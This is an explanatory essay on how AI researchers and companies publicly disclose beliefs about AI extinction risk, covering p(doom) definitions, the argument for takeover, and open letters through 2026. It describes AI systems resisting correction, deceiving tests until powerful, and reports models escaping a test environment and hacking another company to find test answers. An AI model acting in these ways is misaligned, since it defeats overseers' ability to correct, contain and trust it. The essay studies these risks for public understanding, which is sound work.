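# Public disclosure of AI extinction-risk beliefs and its effect on public opinion

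## What researchers believe about AI extinction risk, and why

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. Computer scientists, philosophers and company founders have argued about it for years, and some have said publicly how large they think the risk is and why. A public statement of this kind by a researcher, developer or company is a disclosure.

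Researchers disagree widely about whether AI will cause human extinction. A minority think it more likely than not. A larger group gives it a lower probability, often a few per cent, and others think the chance negligible or the question badly posed. Governments have asked for a common account of the evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) is the latest one. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The contributors reached no shared estimate of the risk. The report covers loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it, and experts' views on its likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

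Some people who build AI also warn about its risks, so the disagreement does not divide neatly between builders and critics. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think the technology free of risk. Clark also called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Warnings from inside the industry puzzle outsiders partly because people can hold both views at once.

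### Why one person can give several numbers

Extinction risk covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. Existential risk also includes disempowerment, a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For example, people could survive for centuries in a world that AI systems run and that they cannot change. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

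Speakers do not keep to these definitions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" for extinction alone, while many others use it for existential risk. The time period and the assumed response of governments and companies matter as much as the outcome. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI permanently ends human control, and that everyone would die in half of those cases. Suppose the researcher also places 40% of the danger in the next ten years, and thinks the danger would double if development continued unimpeded. On these invented figures, eight different questions about the risk have answers that range from 4% to 40%:

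| Period and assumption | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next ten years, with the precautions the researcher expects | 4% | 8% |
| All time, with those precautions | 10% | 20% |
| Next ten years, development unimpeded | 8% | 16% |
| All time, development unimpeded | 20% | 40% |

The largest figure is ten times the smallest, and the researcher has not changed their mind about anything.

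Lists of AI risk estimates mix answers to different questions. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, notes in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. In a 2024 copy of the list, the figure for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is for extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated. The figure for Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is for an AI takeover, so the two can't be meaningfully ranked by size.

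Some critics think the risk itself is vaguely defined. *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) objects to the phrase in its title, which comes from the public warnings of September 2026, and asks what could be similarly bad. Benthall starts from a standard formula, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the hazard times the value of what is exposed to it times its vulnerability. Everyone is exposed, but the hazard is usually given only as "AI", which is too broad a term to make clear what would kill people. This is a fair complaint about many short statements of the risk, though the longer arguments name a fairly specific hazard.

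### The argument for extinction

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend a much stronger conclusion than most worried researchers would accept. They hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it. Most people who take the risk seriously accept weaker forms of the same four claims:

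1. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Training does not let developers choose a system's goals reliably.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals has reason to resist correction and gain resources.
4. Humans might then be unable to recover.

Multiplying the chance that the companies succeed by the chance of each later claim, given the ones before it, helps explain why thoughtful people end up so far apart. Someone who assigns 90% at each stage arrives at about 66%. At 70% the product is 24%, and at 40% it is under 3%, so moderate disagreement at every stage produces a large disagreement in the result. The product is only a rough guide, because a catastrophe could come by some other route. These claims also lead only to loss of control. For extinction to follow, the system must kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of using the resources that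 people need to live.

### Can anyone build such a system?

Few people dispute that companies are trying to build "superintelligence", meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. People disagree about whether the companies can succeed and whether superintelligence is a sensible idea.

One objection to AI extinction risk is that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that such machines may not be possible. If they are, Newport thinks they are many technical innovations away and that enlarging today's language models will not produce them. If that is right, the danger is at least not close. Other sceptics do not rely on this argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash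 Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they still reject extinction scenarios.

They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to change society about as much, but they reject the idea that AI should be understood as something like a separate species. They argue that invention in the laboratory is quick, but turning it into products and reorganising work around those products takes decades. Electric dynamos were widespread for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the whole factory floor. Safety concerns slow adoption further, because hospitals, banks and airlines do not hand important decisions to a system they cannot yet trust.

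Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern people are vastly more powerful than distant ancestors with much the same biology because they have better knowledge and tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool. They therefore compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and in most fields they expect AI alone to have no great advantage. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, treats these predictions as already false or soon to be false. The persuasion prediction is narrow, since changing someone's opinion or getting them to give to charity does not count as making them act against their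 own interest. Still, if both predictions fail, the case for lasting human parity with AI will be much weaker.

### Can developers choose its goals?

Engineers train a modern AI system with an automatic procedure instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts human writing, and later so that its answers and actions earn high scores. Because the procedure rewards behaviour, many different internal goals could produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. In one small example, designers wanted a boat-racing program to win but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle one spot for ever, hitting the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

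Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The worry, as summarised by the writer Scott Alexander in a passage quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, is that developers do not yet know how to give AI specific goals. He says they have been adding surface tendencies towards compliance and relying on the systems being too dumb for mistakes to matter.

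Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) argues against the book that a computer program has no goals at all, though it grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers its title question with "nothing much". Humans want to survive and dominate because evolution built those drives into them, and it is not obvious why a text predictor should acquire similar ones.

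Gowers made much the same objection to Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in January 2025. He now counts it among the arguments that come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders. One rejoinder is that a system can act as if it has a goal without having feelings. A chess program has no desire to win, but its opponent does best to assume that it will protect its king and exploit every mistake. If a system reliably picks actions that lead to some result, people can predict its behaviour by treating that result as its goal. The objection therefore works well against the idea of a resentful machine, but less well against the argument for extinction risk. It is still an open question whether future systems will pursue results steadily, over long periods and in unfamiliar situations, or only intermittently, when someone uses them.

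An objection that is harder to answer accepts that AI systems will have goals but disputes that those goals will be alien to humans. Models learn from human writing, which is full of moral argument and everyday kindness, so they may absorb human values along with grammar. Developers would then need to make only modest corrections, which is far easier than specifying all of ethics from scratch. The usual reply is that the data include the words of swindlers as well as kind people, so a model can imitate either, and that predicting a value is different from holding it. Later training for success at long tasks may also change whatever values the model absorbed.

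The risk depends heavily on how closely an AI's values must match human values for it to be safe. Joe Carlsmith has an essay on this question, which is among the critiques of the book collected in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* If the match must be almost exact, the values AI imperfectly picks up from human text offer little comfort. A rough likeness might be enough if the system only has to refrain from seizing power. Nobody has settled this question, and it accounts for much of the gap between risk estimates of 5% and 95%.

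### Would it resist correction?

Almost any goal an AI system might have, including one its developers did not intend, is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to achieve if the system is shut down or retrained. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate people, but it could make more paperclips if it controlled the world's factories and nobody could turn it off.

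Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations would never let an over-literal or reckless system make important decisions. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once. They argue that a system must behave well in many less important decisions before it reaches important ones, so organisations would reject such systems early.

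Testing is a better safeguard against a clumsy AI than against a deceptive one, which might behave well until it had enough power to stop if it could tell when it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect the inside of a system, as no employer can with an employee, and use other AI systems to look for deception. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would defeat such checks. Good behaviour in a test is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the system cannot recognise the test or that inspection would reveal any deception.

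### Could humans recover?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI to a chess game between a human champion and a modern program, in which nobody can predict the winning move but the program is sure to win. The analogy is partly reasonable, because a person can have good grounds to expect defeat without knowing how it will happen. But it assumes that the real world is enough like chess, which has fixed rules, two players and complete information. Armies, police, rival AI systems and long delays could all cause even a brilliant plan to fail.

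A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third deserves more attention than it usually gets. If weaker systems fail first, in alarming but survivable ways, people will have a warning and time to respond. They may have neither if the first serious failure comes from a system that can already hide its intentions and defend itself.

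Narayanan and Kapoor's counter-proposal is to keep capable AI systems from gaining power. Operators can give each system only the access it needs, install automatic cut-offs, record its actions and make them reversible. Governments and companies can strengthen computer networks and screen purchases of materials for biological weapons. These defences work the same way whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or an AI acting alone, so they are useful even if the extinction argument is wrong. The disagreement about superintelligence also applies here, since it is unresolved whether these defences would hold against an AI far more capable than the people who designed them.

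### The speed-up

AI can do AI research, and this makes many researchers more worried than the four claims alone would. If each model helps build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could accelerate sharply. Clark wrote in May 2026 that developers might soon have a system smart enough to develop its own successor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

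Speed matters because most of the reassuring answers above take time. Gradual deployment, warnings from smaller accidents, careful inspection and new laws all depend on the systems under study today resembling those in use next year. If AI improved rapidly, systems whose own alignment was uncertain would also do part of the alignment work, and an undetected flaw in one generation could pass into the next.

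Sceptics doubt the predicted consequences of automating AI research more than the automation itself. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement in models from faster change in the world, because better models may not remove many of the barriers to that change. Narayanan developed the point in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that "recursive self-improvement" could mean software that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, which is an old technique, or it could mean replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. Neither leads automatically to superintelligence. Even with better models, a new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

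That example shows why the benefits of AI may come slowly, but it is less convincing about why the dangers must also come slowly. A system that copied itself on to other computers would not have to wait for a clinical trial. Narayanan also says the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He and Kapoor present their account as the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they consider, so someone could accept it as the most likely future and still assign a 5% probability to extinction.

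### What a small probability is worth

People who worry about a 5% or even a 0.1% chance of extinction usually reason from the size of the stakes. Gowers applies this reasoning to mathematicians' work on AI safety, calculating that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, even a chance of extinction far below one half would justify a great deal of effort.

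Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers used in such calculations. They distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty that comes mostly from unpredictable events. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements were imprecise, and further observation resolved the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more research would not remove the uncertainty. They place catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid and call it a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. In the title of a 2024 essay, included in their list of essays *At a glance*, they call existential-risk probabilities too unreliable to inform policy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which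 the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they argue for making society more resilient instead of imposing emergency restrictions on AI companies.

Those who distrust a precise p(doom) have good grounds, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. But the difficulty of estimating the risk doesn't show that it is small. The asteroid is also an odd comparison for anyone who wants less alarm, since astronomers announced its 2% chance of impact and kept watching it.

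### How disclosure could change minds

People who hear a researcher say that AI might kill everyone could respond in at least three ways, and the differences affect what any study of public opinion can show.

The statement might tell the person of a risk they had not considered. Someone who thinks of AI as a source of job losses and fake videos may never have asked whether it could cause human extinction. A single sentence could be enough to make them aware of the risk, and it would matter little who said it. People who already know the idea from films or the news would learn nothing new this way.

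Disclosure might work by showing the public that experts hold the belief. Many people have heard of a machine takeover and dismissed it as science fiction. Learning that the people who build AI systems take it seriously gives them a reason to reconsider, even if they cannot repeat any of the arguments. If so, the effect depends on trust. Benthall remarks that the latest warnings arrived as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a listener who suspects a sales pitch may discount the warning or turn against the speaker. News that experts disagree could also weaken the effect.

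Or the listener might instead be convinced by the reasons, such as that training does not pin down a system's goals, or that a system with the wrong goals would gain from avoiding correction. This is the hardest route for the audience, who must follow several linked claims and may stop at the first objection they think of. Attitudes based on reasons people understand might last longer than attitudes borrowed from an authority, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

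Gowers has described how he came to take the risk seriously. He had long known about it, and knew that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was, but climate change remained his "anxiety of choice". Part of him avoided the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities that believing in the danger would bring. In three hours of conversation with Yudkowsky, he offered, by his own account, little more than beginner's objections. He began to study the question in earnest only after a colleague who had given up mathematics for AI safety asked him to join an advisory panel, and he then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours. He now wants others to take the problem seriously but is too uncertain to recommend any particular view of how likely extinction is.

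## Public statements from 2014 to August 2026

Most people who have heard outside of fiction that AI could kill everyone probably heard it in news coverage of an interview or an open letter. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, but neither gave a probability.

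The first large open letter, released in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, was much milder. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it at the start, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research that would secure AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It argued that AI's influence on society would grow, so "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction or give any probabilities.

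Hawking, Musk, Yudkowsky and Soares all signed. So did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk. Yudkowsky and LeCun could both sign the text, so their signatures showed very little about how dangerous either of them thought AI was.

### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

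In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a far more demanding letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

The signers wrote that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation. This describes existential risk, though the same paragraph also raises propaganda and lost jobs, and the letter neither uses the word "extinction" nor gives a probability. Its footnotes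 cite both Carlsmith on power-seeking AI and a paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of existing language models, so people with quite different worries could find their concerns reflected in it.

The letter's request was easy to refuse because it was so specific. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Few people at the leading laboratories signed, and no pause followed.

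Geoffrey Hinton left Google a few weeks later. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hinton said he wanted to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. He had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him, according to Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Hinton's giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, which usually requires no sacrifice, but it isn't evidence about whether he was right.

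### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which people have since quoted more than any other such statement. The signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement. They included the heads of three frontier companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed. LeCun, who worked at Meta, did not, and neither did any other Meta leader.

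Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the text to one sentence so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could sign it. He told Roose that a long list of proposed policies would have diluted the message, and told *Fortune* that people might also object to small details. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He also said that even within the AI community, people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

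The statement showed that many eminent people were willing to use the word "extinction" in public. Pollsters also put the full statement to the public, which was possible because it was short.

The statement leaves out how AI would kill people, how likely this is, when it might happen and what anyone should do. People who put the risk at 1% this century and people who put it at 90% in the next ten years could both sign it in good faith, because a priority depends on the stakes as well as the odds. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which many readers would take as a claim about size or likelihood, although the signers had agreed only to a claim about priority.

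### Critics of the warnings

Some critics thought the statement served the companies' interests. Meyer argued that its lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to executives like Altman, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated it as possible hype.

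The executives' other proposals that month are mixed evidence about their motives. Altman had told the US Senate that AI needed regulation, and he supported requiring developers of the largest models to get a government licence. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to invite a regulator, but licences can keep out smaller competitors. Politicians including J.D. Vance have since argued that AI regulation would entrench the established firms.

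Self-interest is a much weaker explanation for the other signers. Hinton had just left the industry. Bengio worked at a university, as did Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. The executives' motive to exaggerate is a reason to give their word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

Other critics argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was more worried that AI would damage society slowly, as he thinks social media has. Hendrycks said in the press release that the world must deal with existing harms too. Meyer asked one of the signers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, about the risk that his own cause could lose attention. McKibben replied that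 he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might act in time on one of these problems. Experimenters have since tested whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms.

### A book and a proposed ban

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* explains that "it" in the title means superintelligence and "dies" is literal. The title is a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built superintelligence with anything like current methods, and leaves open how likely that is or when it might happen. A reader who fully agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could still put the chance of extinction this century well below 100%, for instance because they expect governments to stop the project. Of all the major public statements in this period,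 the book has the strongest conclusion and gives by far the fullest reasons.

The Future of Life Institute published its short *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later, on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 700 people signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's website later showed more than 134,000 signatures.

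The statement itself does not use the word "extinction." The introductory note lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. According to the note, leading companies hope to build the technology in the coming decade, but neither text gives a time frame for the danger or an estimate of it.

The signers were a more varied group than those of any earlier AI letter. The launch release, reposted the following spring in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton and Bengio together with Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It does not name the head of any frontier company. The signers' concerns also differed widely. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI systems that cannot harm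 people, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to companies that build AI to "groom our kids" and sell advertising. Signing this statement is good evidence that someone opposes a rush to superintelligence, but not that they expect extinction.

Russell came closest to citing odds. He wrote that, by its developers' own account, superintelligence has "a significant chance" of causing human extinction. He was describing the developers' view, and "significant" could mean 2% or 50%.

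### Pacing the Frontier

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to talk about slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next week, in a memo covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced work "when needed". On 21 July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

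A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the following day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

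The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one. The letter's stated reason for concern is automated research under competitive pressure. It includes no probability or date and does not mention extinction.

The signers were much closer to the technology than those of earlier letters. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with its wording. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 names or placeholders. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous.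 The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

Readers of an open letter can rarely work out what share of a group agrees with it, because nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign. For this letter, LinkedIn staff numbers provide a rough denominator. Andrew Trask used them to calculate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, includes these figures in his commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The percentages do not measure how many employees fear extinction, since some who do may have stayed silent to protect their careers, and some signatories do not fear it much.

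Seventy signers had added comments by the end of the first day, and their views differed widely even though they had signed the same text. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years and compared a conflict with it to a chess game, writing, "You will just lose." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made existential risks much more likely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that "we may never need".

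### Many warnings, few explanations, hardly any numbers

Six of the main statements compare as follows:

| Statement | Mentions extinction? | Reasons | Probability | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | No | Brief | None | More safety research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No, but raises loss of control | Brief | None | Six-month pause |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Yes | None | None | Make it a global priority |
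| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Yes | A whole book | Close to certain, if anyone builds it | Don't build it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | In the introduction only | A list of concerns | None | Conditional ban |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | No | Brief | None | Tools for a slowdown |

Of these texts, the heads of frontier companies signed only one that mentions extinction, and it gives no reasons. The text that gives the fullest reasons has two authors, neither of whom works for an AI company. This is roughly what one would expect, because each claim added to an open letter gives some potential signers a reason to refuse. A numerical estimate of the risk gives nearly everyone a reason, since people who are worried about the same thing seldom agree on how likely it is.

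Individuals' public remarks are often vague too. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", which describes how bad the outcome could be but not how likely it is. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer who signed the 2026 letter, wrote that most industry leaders have in mind "an uncomfortably high probability" that things could go terribly wrong. Readers cannot tell from this whether the leaders think the chance is 3% or 30%, or whether "terribly wrong" means that everyone dies.

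Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has been more forthcoming. In July 2026, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published an essay that called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as described in Axios' *First look*. He gave probabilities for several possible futures and publicly revised them after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, while warning that they were just guesses. Others can therefore see how much the letter changed his estimates and later check how well he judged it.

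### Should people say what they privately believe?

Hendrycks's remark about leaders who worried only in private relates to a long argument within the AI safety community. Some members think people who believe AI may kill everyone should say exactly that, while others think a softer message, or one about nearer dangers, will achieve more.

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published an angry essay on the subject. They had talked to researchers, investors and politicians about a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They repeatedly heard that stopping would be best but was infeasible, and that anyone who proposed it would lose the credibility needed to achieve smaller goals. The people who reasoned this way concluded that they should be tactical without telling outright lies.

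Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. They said that progress towards AGI should already have stopped and that, if it continues, there is "more than a 10% chance we all die". They claimed that many people in AI safety agreed but publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies" instead, under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that theirs was a minority view. On this account, silence also makes the people who do speak look like cranks, which gives others a stronger reason to keep quiet.

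They offered no count of the people who privately agreed with them, so readers could not check how large this group was. The most popular reply was an objection to the word "lying". The commenter argued that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, and that someone who believes an ideal society would pause AI can likewise support a scaling policy in this one. I think the comparison is fair only if the campaigner doesn't mislead people about preferring $20, a condition the commenter also stated.

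People who dealt with governments were often more forgiving. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation about the essay, one participant agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. She had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour. But after moving to Washington, she had become more sympathetic to people who work with officials, and the charges of lying and cowardice felt wrong to her.

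In mid-2025, a few months before his book came out, Soares argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He described a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

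In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file what were roughly annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill was already slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill's mildness was the problem. He argued that politicians saw it as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He conceded that the episode could not show which of them was right.

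Soares's newer evidence was the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. The praise is encouraging for Soares, but it comes from a small group of people who agreed to read the book, and he had no gentler book to compare it with. It also doesn't resolve his opponents' main worry, since the officials' public silence suggests that they still saw a risk in speaking.

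In the replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that people should state their concerns plainly and without shame. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience does not find it obvious. He said listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and feel less free to ask why anyone would believe it. Soares answered that he wanted people to stop getting lost in disputes over whether the risk is 25% or 90% when they agree that the whole enterprise is reckless, and that he did not want anyone to feign certainty.

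Another commenter warned against trying to sound reasonable by arguing that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention because the disaster would be so large, since many people have learned to ignore anyone who says this. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and considered it a failure of courage when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. He also claimed that almost nobody who has studied the question thinks the chance is small, and other commenters corrected him. One recalled that Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, had put it at around 1%. Someone with Pope's estimate would be candid in telling people that the risk is low.

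"Pacing the Frontier" reopened the dispute. Soares called it progress but also "softpedaling". He objected to the signers' opening statement that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. He said that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it at once. He was most critical of the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing in need of only a little care. He also thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because the public could take it to mean the recent hacking incident while signers could take it to mean the end of humanity.

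Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought the drafters were right to leave it that way. He would have preferred Soares's wording, that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control, but believed that far fewer people would have signed a letter containing the word "stop". One of his readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public signals of this kind give them political cover to act. Another reader expected the letter to achieve little, and compared its signers to the physicists who built nuclear weapons and then failed to persuade governments to give them up.

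## Company documents, disclosure laws and limits on what employees may say

When an AI researcher posts a personal estimate of extinction risk, it doesn't commit the researcher's employer to anything. Lawyers and executives closely check a company's formal statements, including safety policies, test reports and legally required filings, and the company can't easily disown them afterwards. These documents are therefore an obvious place to look for what AI developers believe. They cover dangerous capabilities at length but contain very little about how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

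### Thresholds instead of probabilities

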